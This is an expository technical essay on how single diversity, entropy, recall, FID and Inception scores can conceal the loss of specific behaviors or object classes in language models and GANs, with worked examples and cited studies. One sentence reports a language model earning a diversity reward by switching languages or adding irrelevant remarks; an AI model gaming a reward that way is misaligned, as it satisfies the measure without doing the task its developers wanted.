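# When Diversity, Entropy and Recall Scores Hide the Loss of Particular Behaviors

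## What coverage scores measure, and why they cannot say which behavior is missing

A generative model is a program trained on many examples to produce new text, images or other data like them. Its developers want good outputs, and usually varied ones, and they track variety with an aggregate coverage metric. This is a single number for how varied the outputs are, or for how much of a reference set they cover, summed over all kinds of output. Gains in some kinds of output can therefore outweigh losses in others, so a model can lose a particular behavior that people wanted and still score better.

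*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared language models for mathematics and reasoning before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The study recorded which questions each version solved at least once, allowing roughly a thousand to sixteen thousand attempts per question in the main comparisons. After training, ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions that its predecessor had never solved, but failed every attempt at 175 that its predecessor had solved. Accuracy on a single attempt rose after training. In some of the trained models, average token entropy, a common measure of how undecided a model is from one word to the next, rose too, so someone tracking only these two measures in those models would have seen improvement and missed any lost questions.

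### Models, samples and behaviors

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and sampling draws responses at random in proportion to those probabilities. The model builds each response from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the sampling settings change the probability of each token. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a top-p cutoff removes the unlikely ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses 16 responses per prompt, sampled at temperature 0.6 with a top-p cutoff of 0.95. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) uses 10, sampled at temperature 1.0 with no cutoff. Any diversity score describes a model together with its sampling settings, so comparing two models requires the same settings for both.

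Almost no two long responses match word for word, so identifying behaviors requires a rule for sorting responses into kinds. For example, an assistant that receives an ambiguous request may answer the most likely interpretation, list several interpretations, refuse, or ask a clarifying question. A behavior's rate is its share of the responses to a stated set of prompts. A mode is one distinct kind of output, such as a behavior, an object class in a picture, an answer or a solution method. Mode dropping means that a model fails to produce some modes found in its reference data. Mode collapse means that its outputs concentrate on a few modes. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) uses "mode collapse" for both, but the distinction is useful here because a model can drop a mode while becoming less concentrated overall.

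Many of these losses arise when developers turn a base model into an assistant. A base model is the product of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. For the open model family Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues report that this stage used 6 trillion tokens. The next stage is post-training, which in Olmo 3's main versions consists of supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning. Post-training is meant to change the distribution of outputs, for example by making wrong answers rarer, so a shift in the distribution is a problem only if something worth keeping is lost.

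"Loss" also has to be defined practically, because a response can be possible and still almost never appear. Wu and colleagues point out that the usual final step of a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite response has some chance of appearing unless the settings exclude it. Many correct responses are still too improbable to turn up in any realistic number of samples. Wu and colleagues therefore count a question as accessible only if the chance of a correct answer exceeds a stated threshold. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compared the one-word answers of 105 language models, describes a similar pattern in everyday use. Deployed models can produce words such as "orange" and "tomato" but rarely give them as answers, and when asked for something unusual, they tend to give the most common unusual answer. In what follows, a rate of zero means a rate too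 low to matter in use.

### Entropy, pairwise difference and recall

Suppose that a sorting rule puts a model's outputs into n behaviors with shares p₁, p₂, …, pₙ that add up to 1. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero if all outputs show the same behavior and reaches its maximum, ln n, if all n behaviors are equally common. The exponential of entropy, e^H, is easier to interpret because it is the effective number of behaviors. A model with an effective number of 3.6 is as varied, by this measure, as one that divides its outputs equally among 3.6 behaviors.

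The effective number comes from ecology, where it measures the diversity of species rather than behaviors. Tom Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains it as average rarity. A species with share p has rarity 1/p, and the effective number is the geometric mean of these rarities, weighted by share. This equals e^H, where H is the entropy. Leinster's example is the eight species of great apes. Because 99.99% of all individuals are human, the effective number is barely above one. The same formula applies to shares of tokens, final answers or solution strategies, and entropy can rise at one of these levels while falling at another.

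Pairwise difference takes another route to much the same thing. It is the probability that two outputs drawn at random show different behaviors:

G = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Researchers often have no agreed list of behaviors, so they measure how similar two outputs are instead of deciding whether both show the same behavior. An encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns each output into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the score is the average distance between pairs of embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues compute one such average for sentences. For images, researchers usually average LPIPS, a perceptual distance, over pairs of pictures.

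The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in a paper of that name, builds an effective number out of these pairwise similarities. For a sample of m outputs, one fills an m × m table K with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and divides every entry by m. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₘ of the resulting matrix are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for shares:

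Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Suppose that of 20 outputs, 14 show one behavior, 4 a second, 1 a third and 1 a fourth, and that similarity is 1 within a behavior and 0 between behaviors. The nonzero eigenvalues then equal the behaviors' shares, .70, .20, .05 and .05, and the Vendi score equals e^H. *Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) proves a general theorem connecting eigenvalues with shares. The score is still widely used, and *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) uses it as the primary measure of diversity in language-model reasoning. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a survey of such measures, most measures based on a dataset's overall distribution amount to an effective number of distinct elements or modes.

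Recall differs from all of these in that it needs a reference, such as the training data or a collection of human responses. If behavior i has share rᵢ in the reference, then

recall = sum of rᵢ over the behaviors that the model covers

A coverage score needs a rule for what counts as covered. Under the simplest rule, a model covers a behavior if it produces it at all. Image researchers usually count a real picture as covered if a generated one is close to it in an embedding. They pair recall with precision, which measures how many of the model's outputs are realistic.

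Some researchers have deliberately designed diversity scores that don't use a reference dataset. *Random Network Distillation as a Diversity Metric* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) lists independence from the training data among the properties a good metric should have. Two companies with private datasets could then compare their face generators, and a model that had merely memorized its training set would not automatically get the top score. These are sensible aims for a general-purpose score, but they also mean that the calculation contains no information about which outputs anyone expected to find.

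### Swapping the labels

Entropy and pairwise difference depend only on the shares of the behaviors, not on which behavior has which share. Suppose a model asks clarifying questions 10% of the time and never refuses. If those two shares were swapped, so that it refused 10% of the time and never asked, H, e^H and G would not change. The same is true of any rearrangement of the shares. So when some behavior is absent or rare, the entropy value cannot show whether it is the target behavior. More data or more decimal places do not help, because the labels are lost when the terms are summed.

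One might hope to recover it by reporting several scores at once. Ecologists have a whole family of effective numbers, the Hill numbers, with a setting q that controls how much weight rare species receive:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0 the formula counts the species present, as q approaches 1 it becomes e^H, and at q = 2 it is 1/Σpᵢ². Leinster illustrates the choice of q with two bird communities. The first has four species, but most individuals belong to one of them. The second has only three of those species, in equal numbers. The first is more diverse at q = 0 and the second is more diverse at high q, and Leinster regards neither view as wrong. But no value of q, or combination of values, identifies the missing species. Leinster proves that the full curve of D_q determines the list of shares completely "apart from which species is which". Adding a species with share zero to the list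 also leaves every Hill number unchanged.

Embedding-based scores such as the Vendi score take the similarities between outputs into account. If a clarifying question resembles a refusal more than it resembles an answer, exchanging the shares of two of these behaviors can change the score. But the score depends only on the table of similarities, so two sets of outputs with the same table get the same score, whatever the outputs are. Friedman and Dieng also prove that outputs with similarity 1 count as one item. If an encoder gives clarifying questions and direct answers the same embedding because both concern train times, a model can replace every question with an answer without changing the score.

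In *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2023) criticize average similarity because it can rate clustered and evenly spread outputs alike, and the Vendi score because an exact duplicate can change it. They propose a replacement based on an "effective number of points" at many scales of distance. Their criticisms are fair, and the replacement may well be a better measure of overall variety. But it also uses only distances as input, and they do not require that any particular output be present.

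Recall is more informative on this point because it weights each behavior by its frequency in the reference. Losing a behavior that makes up 1% of the reference lowers recall by at most .01, however much people value that behavior, and a new behavior with a 2% share more than offsets the loss. If two behaviors are equally frequent in the reference, recall is the same whichever one goes missing.

Another weakness of the yes-or-no rule for coverage is that a behavior can become very rare and still count. Even a recall score computed only for the affected group can miss a steep drop in how often it appears. *Self-Diagnosing GAN* (2021) reports an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Mustaches appear in 4.155% of the real photographs but in only 0.157% of the faces from a standard image generator, a 26-fold reduction. Yet recall over the real faces with mustaches was .391,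 similar to the .353 to .411 for the other uncommon attributes compared, several of which had declined far less.

### A worked example

This example uses five behaviors, A, B, C, D and T, where T is the target. T could be asking a clarifying question, and the others could be four ways of responding without asking. The reference is a set of human responses to the same prompts.

| | Reference | Old model | New model |
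|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A | .50 | .70 | .40 |
| Share of B | .20 | .20 | .30 |
| Share of C | .15 | .05 | .20 |
| Share of D | .10 | 0 | .10 |
| Share of T | .05 | .05 | 0 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.333 | 0.871 | 1.280 |
| Effective number | 3.79 | 2.39 | 3.60 |
| Pairwise difference | .675 | .465 | .70 |
| Recall (covered reference mass) | 1.00 | .90 | .95 |

The old model produces T at the human rate of 5%, while the new model never produces it. Yet every score in the lower half of the table improves, and pairwise difference rises to .70, above the reference's .675, even though the reference contains a behavior that the new model lacks. No Hill number reveals the loss either. A plain count of behaviors gives four for both models, and every q above zero ranks the new model higher.

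The new model is also closer to the human distribution on a stricter score, one that credits each behavior only up to its reference share instead of checking whether the model produces it at all. The score is the sum, over all behaviors, of the smaller of the model's share and the reference share. The old model gets .05 for C, nothing for D and full credit for the rest, a total of .80. The new model gets .40 for A, nothing for T and full credit for the rest, a total of .85. In a sense the new model really is closer. It has lost T, a 5% behavior, but larger discrepancies in A, C and D have shrunk or vanished, and the score counts every percentage point equally.

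If the new model instead keeps T at 10% and drops D, entropy, effective number and pairwise difference are the same as in the last column. Recall falls from .95 to .90 because D is more common than T in the reference, so the model that keeps the target has lower recall than the one that drops it.

A reader who knows the reference shares could infer from a recall of .95 that T is missing, because no other combination of shares adds up to .05. This depends on the example being so small. Even here, a recall of .85 would be ambiguous, because either C alone or both D and T could be missing. The inference also requires a table of behaviors and their frequencies, and anyone who has that table can look up each behavior's rate.

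The rise in entropy is the net result of two changes. If the old model had lost T and nothing else had changed, its remaining shares would have grown proportionally to .737, .211 and .053, and entropy would have fallen by 0.163 nats, from 0.871 to 0.708. The more even spread over A, B, C and D raised entropy by 0.572 nats, from 0.708 to 1.280, which hid the drop from losing T.

### How much entropy changes when one behavior goes

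The loss of T in the example is visible once we isolate it, but for rarer behaviors even the isolated effect is slight. Let e be the rate of the target behavior and H(rest) the entropy of the other behaviors among themselves. The chain rule for entropy, which Leinster proves, splits the total entropy into two steps, first whether an output shows the target and then, if it does not, which other behavior it shows.

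H(before) = h(e) + (1 − e) · H(rest)

Here h(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) is the entropy of a two-way split into e and 1 − e. If the target disappears and the other shares grow in proportion, the first step vanishes and only H(rest) remains. Subtracting gives

change in entropy = e · H(rest) − h(e)

The term h(e) is the entropy lost because outputs no longer divide between the target behavior and the rest, and e · H(rest) is the entropy gained because the outputs that used to show the target are now spread over the other behaviors. Entropy can therefore fall by at most h(e), and it rises if H(rest) is greater than h(e)/e.

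| Rate of the lost behavior | Largest possible fall (nats) | Entropy rises if H(rest) exceeds | Effective number of other behaviors at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.199 | 3.97 | 53 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 5.60 | 270 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 7.91 | 2,700 |

If a behavior appears in 1% of outputs, losing it completely lowers the effective number by at most 5.4%, and by less if the remaining outputs are varied. Small changes among the other outputs can easily offset that drop. For example, if the other 99% of outputs are split 70–30 between two behaviors, and that split becomes 50–50 as the 1% behavior disappears, entropy rises from 0.661 to 0.693.

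With a short list of named behaviors, H(rest) will hardly ever reach 5.6 nats, so removal by itself lowers entropy a little. Finer sorting rules are another matter. If each distinct answer or wording counts as its own kind, effective numbers in the hundreds are quite possible. The target behavior then has variety of its own, since there are many ways to word a clarifying question, and the formula needs one more term:

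change in entropy = e · (H(rest) − H(target)) − h(e)

H(target) is the entropy among the different forms of the target behavior. If the target behavior is as varied as the rest of the outputs, removing it lowers the total entropy by h(e), which is 0.056 nats when the target makes up 1% of outputs. If it is more varied, the drop is larger. The same arithmetic applies to the Vendi score, for which Friedman and Dieng prove a matching rule, as long as the target outputs have zero similarity to all others.

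Pairwise difference, G, is even less sensitive. If the target behavior has share e, and S is the sum of squared shares among the other behaviors, removing the target changes G by e² − (2e − e²)S. For a behavior with a 1% share, G falls by at most .0198, which happens when all other outputs are alike. With ten equally common other behaviors, it falls by about .002.

### Scores that rise, stay flat or fall

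Losses of this kind occur in three situations, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. In the first, the score may rise while the behavior declines, as in the worked example. *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a mild real case in faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator. Its method left the generator unchanged and searched its inputs for faces that were rarer and more different from one another. Recall rose from .56 to .65 and LPIPS from .73 to .76. Hats became more frequent, from 7.8% to 11.0% of faces, and so did baldness. Earrings fell from 6.2% to 4.9%, sideburns from 5.4% to 4.6% and goatees from 5.0% to 4.5%. The starting percentages are based on only 1,000 faces, so the smaller drops could be chance, but Lee and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that these three features often disappear when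 a hat is added. None of the three vanished altogether. One overall score did get worse. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, rose from 4.17 to 7.38 (lower is better). That increase is a warning of sorts, but it doesn't show that earrings became less common.

A score can also rise because of unwanted variety. In an experiment in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for correct mathematical answers that shared few four-word sequences with its other answers. The model often earned the diversity reward by writing in another language or adding remarks on how hard the problem was.

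A coverage score can stay flat because gains and losses cancel. Wu and colleagues report an example from part of the LiveBench test, where the model AceReason-7B and its predecessor each solved 12 questions, or 24.0%. Only ten of those questions were the same. AceReason-7B had lost two and gained two others, which the percentage doesn't show. Two questions are too few to prove much, because a question that a model solves only once in several thousand attempts may go unsolved when the same model is run again. Still, the example shows that an unchanged score is not evidence that the same questions were solved.

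In the third situation the score falls, which correctly signals a loss of variety but does not show which behavior is missing. Khoriaty and colleagues measured diversity by having a separate base model read a set of responses one after another and recording how surprising the last one remained, with a deduction for incoherent text. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the score was .481 for the base model, .329 after supervised fine-tuning, .286 after preference training and .281 after reinforcement learning. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) instead compares outputs with training text. In one of its comparisons, an OLMo model reaches an effective number of 288 under plain sampling, against 310 for the text it learned from. Both results are good evidence that variety has shrunk, but neither identifies what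 was lost. *Beyond One Output* (2026) argues more generally that single scores obscure how a lack of variety shows itself.

A fall in diversity may be partly welcome, because some of it can come from removing errors. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues recomputed diversity among correct outputs only. On IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the fall remained. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, only 38% remained, so most of that fall came from losing wrong programs.

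The removal formula shows roughly how little a drop in the score reveals about any one behavior. In the same experiments, the average Vendi score per prompt fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 after post-training, a drop of roughly 0.64 nats on the logarithmic scale. If a behavior that made up 1% of the base model's outputs disappeared completely, and counted as a single kind unlike all the others, its loss would account for at most 0.056 of those 0.64 nats. We would expect a drop of about the same size, within a few hundredths of a nat, whether or not the behavior survived.

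## Image generators, 2016 to 2019: good overall scores with missing objects and classes

A lost behavior is easier to recognize in pictures than in text, because it can be an object, such as a wardrobe that hardly ever appears in generated bedrooms. Much of the early work on such losses concerned generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D receives either a real photograph x or a generated image and estimates the probability that it is real. In the original version, training looks for

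min over G, max over D: E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E stands for an average over photographs or over random inputs. The discriminator gets better at telling the two kinds of image apart, and the generator gets better at producing images that the discriminator rates as real.

### Why a GAN can leave things out

This arrangement doesn't directly require the generator to produce every kind of image in the training data. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the discriminator processes each image separately. If the generator's outputs start to become similar, the discriminator's feedback can push them all in the same direction, and nothing in the calculation makes them differ. One remedy they proposed was to let the discriminator compare the images in a batch.

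Li and Malik (2018), in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, drew on earlier theory for two more explanations. A discriminator of limited size cannot in general detect that modes are missing. And under ideal conditions, the most common version of GAN training comes close to minimizing the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(model ‖ data) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where pᵢ is the model's share of behavior i and rᵢ is its share in the data. A behavior that the model never produces adds nothing to this sum. For example, if a generator drops a kind of image that makes up 5% of the data and keeps everything else in proportion, the divergence is only −ln .95, or 0.051 nats. Maximum likelihood, the traditional way of training generative models, minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(data ‖ model), and there the same omission costs infinitely much. Li and Malik warned that the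 reverse-KL result assumes access to the true data distribution, which nobody has in practice, so it explains a tendency at most.

They also concluded that better-looking samples from a GAN might mean that the generator was leaving out the difficult images. Researchers could reasonably compare models trained with maximum likelihood by how good their samples looked, because those models had to account for every training example.

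### Inception Score and FID

Two scores came to dominate the evaluation of GANs. Both rely on Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score:

IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

The classifier gives each generated image x a list of class probabilities, p(y|x), and p(y) is the average of these lists over all images. The exponent equals the entropy of the average list minus the average entropy of the individual lists, so the score is high when each image clearly shows one class and the images together cover many classes. If the classifier were certain about every image, the score would be the effective number of classes. A generator that drew all 1,000 classes equally often would then score 1,000, and one that lost one class and drew the others equally often would score 999,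 whichever class it lost.

Salimans and colleagues found that the score agreed well with human judgments and that partly collapsed models scored low. They called the score a rough guide and recommended calculating it on about 50,000 images. It also ignores the real images that the generator is supposed to imitate and any variety within a class. Borji (2021) noted in a later review, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, that a model could get a high score by memorizing one picture per class.

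Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) brought in the real images. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, they proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). One passes both sets of images through Inception, takes the numerical features from a late layer instead of the class probabilities, and compares their means and covariances:

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr( C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½ )

Here m and C are the mean and covariance matrix of the generated images' features, m_w and C_w are those of the real images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. To test the measure, Heusel and colleagues damaged celebrity portraits with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and black-and-white specks, and replaced some of the portraits with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or fell. These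 were sensible tests of image quality, but none removed one kind of face and left the rest unchanged.

Such a removal can have little effect on FID. Suppose a kind of image makes up a share e of the real data, and its average features lie a distance d from the average of all the other images. If a generator leaves it out and otherwise matches the data, the mean moves by e·d, which adds e²d² to the first term. For a 1% kind, that is one ten-thousandth of d². The covariance term also changes, but it sums differences over all the features, so the total doesn't show where they came from. Two sets of images whose features have the same mean and covariance get a distance of zero, however much they differ in other ways. Borji noted that FID, unlike the Inception Score, can detect a loss of variety within a class. But FID combines quality and diversity in one number. Heusel and colleagues used it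 to show that new learning rates improved a WGAN-GP bedroom generator, cutting its FID from 20.5 to 9.5, but neither score shows whether objects such as curtains appeared as often as in the real images.

### Early attempts to count modes

Some researchers tried to measure mode dropping directly, often with stacked MNIST, an artificial dataset in which each image combines three handwritten digits. The 1,000 possible triples are all about equally common. A trained classifier identifies the digits in each generated image to show which triples a model can produce. *VEEGAN* (2017) reported that a method called Unrolled GAN produced 48.7 of the 1,000 triples, while its own method produced 150. Later methods did far better. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) compared two training objectives on the same small network. The network produced 693 triples with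 a conventional objective and all 1,000 with an objective that scores each generated image relative to a real image.

The classifier's tally shows which triples are missing, but papers usually published only the number found. *PacGAN* (2017) observed that such counts cannot reveal partial collapse within a mode, such as a generator that always writes its sevens in the same handwriting. Stacked MNIST also has no rare modes, which are the ones most easily lost in real data.

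There is usually no complete list of modes for photographs, so *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) estimates the number of distinct images a generator can produce with a test based on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, there is a better than even chance that two share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible dates. Duplicates become likely once the sample size is around the square root of the number of possibilities. Arora and Zhang drew a batch of generated images, had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any pair showed essentially the same picture. If batches of s images often contained a duplicate, they estimated that the generator could produce about s² distinct images.

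A sample of 400 celebrity faces from DCGAN, an early GAN design, had an even chance of containing a duplicate. This implied that DCGAN could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 or so pictures in its training set. With a different method, ALI, the same chance of a duplicate took a sample of 1,000, which implied about a million distinct faces. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training picture, so the generators had not simply memorized their data.

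Arora and Zhang also tested a generator with an Inception Score of 8.59, then the best on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They ran the test separately for each class. Duplicates appeared in batches of 50 for automobiles and frogs, but airplanes, birds, deer and ships needed batches of 500. By the s² rule, that is about 2,500 distinct automobiles and 250,000 distinct airplanes. The test showed which classes had the least variety, but it could not show which automobiles were missing, because the chance that two images match is Σpᵢ². That is one minus the pairwise difference and, like it, does not depend on which images have which probabilities. Arora and Zhang also acknowledged that if a single image made up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 would probably contain duplicates even if the other 90% were extremely varied.

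Richardson and Weiss (2018), in *On GANs and GMMs*, compared generated images with the data instead. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the training images into K bins of similar pictures, and then put each generated image into the bin with the nearest center. For each bin they calculated

z = (p − q) / √( P(1 − P)(1/N_p + 1/N_q) )

where p and q are the shares of training and generated images in the bin, P is the share in both sets combined, and N_p and N_q are the numbers of images. The final score was the proportion of bins in which the two shares differed significantly at the 5% level. With 20,000 images on each side, the test would detect a fall from 1% to about 0.8%.

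With 100 bins of celebrity faces, the score was .12 for a fresh set of real photographs, .42 for WGAN-GP, .68 for DCGAN and .94 for BEGAN, another GAN. The score does not distinguish overfilled bins from underfilled ones or identify which bins they are, but Richardson and Weiss also looked at the images in individual bins. Some bins corresponded to recognizable features such as sunglasses or hats, and BEGAN almost never produced the faces that belonged in certain bins. Inspecting the bins could therefore reveal missing kinds of image that nobody had thought to list. This works only if the clustering puts the feature of interest into a bin of its own. The bins were based on raw pixels, so some captured color or pose instead, and a feature spread thinly over many bins could disappear without changing any one of them much.

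### Missing furniture and missing people

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau, Zhu and colleagues set out to identify which kinds of objects GANs leave out. They studied WGAN-GP, ProGAN and StyleGAN, three GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms. For each GAN, they ran 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones through a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 object classes. They then compared the average area each class occupied in the generated and real images.

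In WGAN-GP's images, beds, curtains and cushions covered too little area. ProGAN left out many people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture. StyleGAN matched the real bedrooms on beds, curtains and cushions, but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. In the images from ProGAN models trained on other scenes, churches lacked people, cars and fences; kitchens lacked chairs and stove exhausts; and living rooms lacked coffee tables and ottomans. Rarity in the data did not fully explain these shortfalls, because the church generator produced too few people even though they were more common in the photographs than some objects it handled better, such as fountains.

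Bau and colleagues also summarized the comparison in a single number, the Fréchet segmentation distance, which uses the same formula as FID but replaces Inception features with the pixel counts of the object classes. The distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for ProGAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, so chance accounts for only part of StyleGAN's distance. StyleGAN was a large improvement over WGAN-GP by this measure, but only the class-by-class comparison revealed the shortage of wardrobes.

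A shortfall in pixels labeled as people could mean that the generator left people out, drew them too small, or drew them too badly for the segmentation network to recognize. To find out which, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing the neglected objects and searched for the closest image that the generator could produce.

Ideally, one would search for random numbers z such that G(z) reproduces the photograph. This failed for ProGAN, whose generator has 15 layers. The search gave poor reconstructions even of images the generator had made itself, so an object missing from a reconstruction could have been a failure of the search. Bau and colleagues therefore split the generator into early and later layers, and searched only for the input to the later layers that would best reproduce the photograph. The later layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, so if they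 cannot produce a certain figure, the whole generator cannot either.

A separate network, trained one layer at a time to run the generator backwards, supplied a starting guess for the search. An optimization procedure then adjusted the input to the generator's later layers to bring the result closer to the photograph, with a penalty for moving far from what the early layers would normally produce. On images made by the generator itself, the reconstructions were more than 99% accurate.

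Large human figures and fences disappeared from the reconstructions of real photographs. The generator rendered the scene as if they had never been there, instead of blurring or distorting them, which helps explain why its pictures could look good on average. These failures are strong evidence that the generator cannot produce the missing objects, but not proof, because a search that works on generated images could still get stuck on a real photograph. A successful reconstruction would not show that the whole generator can produce an object, because the later layers can produce images that the whole generator cannot. The published reconstructions also come from ProGAN, so they do not settle how StyleGAN lost wardrobes.

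### Classes that taught a classifier nothing

Bau and colleagues looked for objects within scenes, while Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, checked entire classes. Using generators that produce an image of a requested ImageNet class, they replaced every image in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class. They then trained a standard classifier on this synthetic set and tested it on real photographs. If the generated spatulas, for example, covered the range of real spatulas, the classifier should recognize real ones about as well as a classifier trained on photographs.

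The generators were BigGAN-deep, which was a leading GAN at the time, and two likelihood-based models, VQ-VAE-2 and a hierarchical autoregressive model (HAM). Top-1 accuracy is the share of real photographs for which the classifier's best guess was right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right class was among its five best guesses.

| Training images | Image width (pixels) | Inception Score | FID | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
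|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 | 331.83 | 2.47 | 73.09% | 91.47% |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 | 109.39 | 11.78 | 42.65% | 65.92% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 | 43.44 | 38.05 | 54.83% | 77.59% |
| Real photographs | 128 | 165.38 | 1.61 | 68.82% | 88.79% |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 | 71.31 | 4.22 | 40.64% | 64.44% |
| HAM | 128 | 17.02 | 46.05 | 54.05% | 77.33% |

At both sizes BigGAN-deep had much the better FID and Inception Score, and its images made much the worse training set. (The abstract reports that BigGAN-deep lowered top-1 accuracy by 27.9% and top-5 accuracy by 41.6%, and Borji's review repeats this. According to the table, the two figures are the wrong way round, and they are relative declines. In percentage points, top-1 accuracy fell by 30.4 and top-5 by 25.6.)

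The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognized none of the real test photographs in four classes: balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula. In six other classes, including red fox and strawberry, it was slightly more accurate than a classifier trained on real images. The classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images recognized some photographs in every class and was more accurate than the BigGAN-deep one in 87.6% of classes. Compared with training on real images, it did worst on guillotine and fur coat.

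An accuracy of zero means that BigGAN-deep's pictures for the balloon label did not train a classifier to recognize real balloons. BigGAN-deep may still have drawn some balloons, because the pictures could have failed by being too alike, badly drawn or wrong. Each class had only 50 test photographs, so the true accuracy could be as high as about 6%. A high accuracy would not guarantee a good generator. Ravuri and Vinyals noted that a generator that had memorized its training set would match the accuracy of real data, and that one that mixed realistic images with obvious noise could also do well. The method also requires labels, so it can show a problem with balloons but not with, say, balloons seen from below unless someone has labeled those separately.

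Further evidence came from truncation, which restricts the generator's random inputs so that the images become cleaner but less varied. At the strictest setting, 0.20, BigGAN-deep's Inception Score was 339.06, higher than the real photographs' score, but a classifier trained on its images reached a top-1 accuracy of only 5.11%. Unlike the Inception Score, FID was poor at this setting, at 20.75. Its best value, 7.42, came at 1.00, where accuracy was 39.07%, but accuracy was highest at 1.50.

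Averaging over classes explains only part of the disagreement between FID and accuracy. Ravuri and Vinyals also used VQ-VAE-2 to encode and reconstruct the real training images. The reconstructions looked almost identical to the originals and gave a top-1 accuracy of 69.90%, but their FID was 8.69, worse than BigGAN-deep's 7.42. FID evidently penalizes some differences that people barely notice, which probably accounts for part of VQ-VAE-2's poor FID of 38.05.

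Ravuri and Vinyals advised against calculating FID separately for each class, because FID is biased when the number of images is small and ImageNet has only about a thousand training images per class. Borji describes a class-aware version that averages the distances for each class, which again hides the individual classes. Researchers later calculated recall for individual BigGAN classes.

### The case for a single score

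Developers still had good reasons to use FID. It needs 50,000 generated images and one pass through an existing classifier, so Heusel and colleagues could recalculate it after every 1,000 training updates of a DCGAN. The classification test required training a new classifier each time, which in 2019 took about 10 hours and $15, or 45 minutes and $85. Developers could afford that for a finished model but not for every checkpoint. Checking object classes requires a suitable segmentation network and a person to read the results.

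Single scores also often ranked models correctly. Bau and colleagues found that better models matched the object statistics better overall, and presented their tools as a complement to FID. Richardson and Weiss compared the Inception Score with their bin test while training a WGAN-GP model on CIFAR-10, and the two measures agreed until near the end. A developer could probably have used such a score to choose among similar GANs for the same data without making a serious mistake.

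How misleading FID was depended on the comparison. For someone who wanted synthetic training data, choosing BigGAN-deep's truncation setting by FID would have lowered the classifier's top-1 accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Choosing BigGAN-deep over VQ-VAE-2 by FID would have lowered it by at least 12 points. Even with the truncation setting that gave the best accuracy, a classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images would have misclassified every test photograph of a balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener or spatula.

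## Precision and recall for generative models, 2018 to 2025: what a recall score detects and misses

FID combines quality and coverage in one number, so a poor value can mean that a model's outputs look wrong or that some kinds of output are missing. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this ambiguity by comparing a reference set of real photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes with other sets of real photographs from one to ten classes. A set missing one of the five classes had about the same FID as a set with all five and one extra class. The Inception Score, which doesn't use a reference set, generally rose with each added class, including classes absent from the reference set.

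Trained models could be just as hard to tell apart. Two GANs trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, both had an FID of 49. One produced clear digits but left out some of the ten, while the other produced bad versions of all ten. A digit classifier's average confidence was 96.7% on the clear digits and 88.6% on the bad ones.

### Separating quality from coverage

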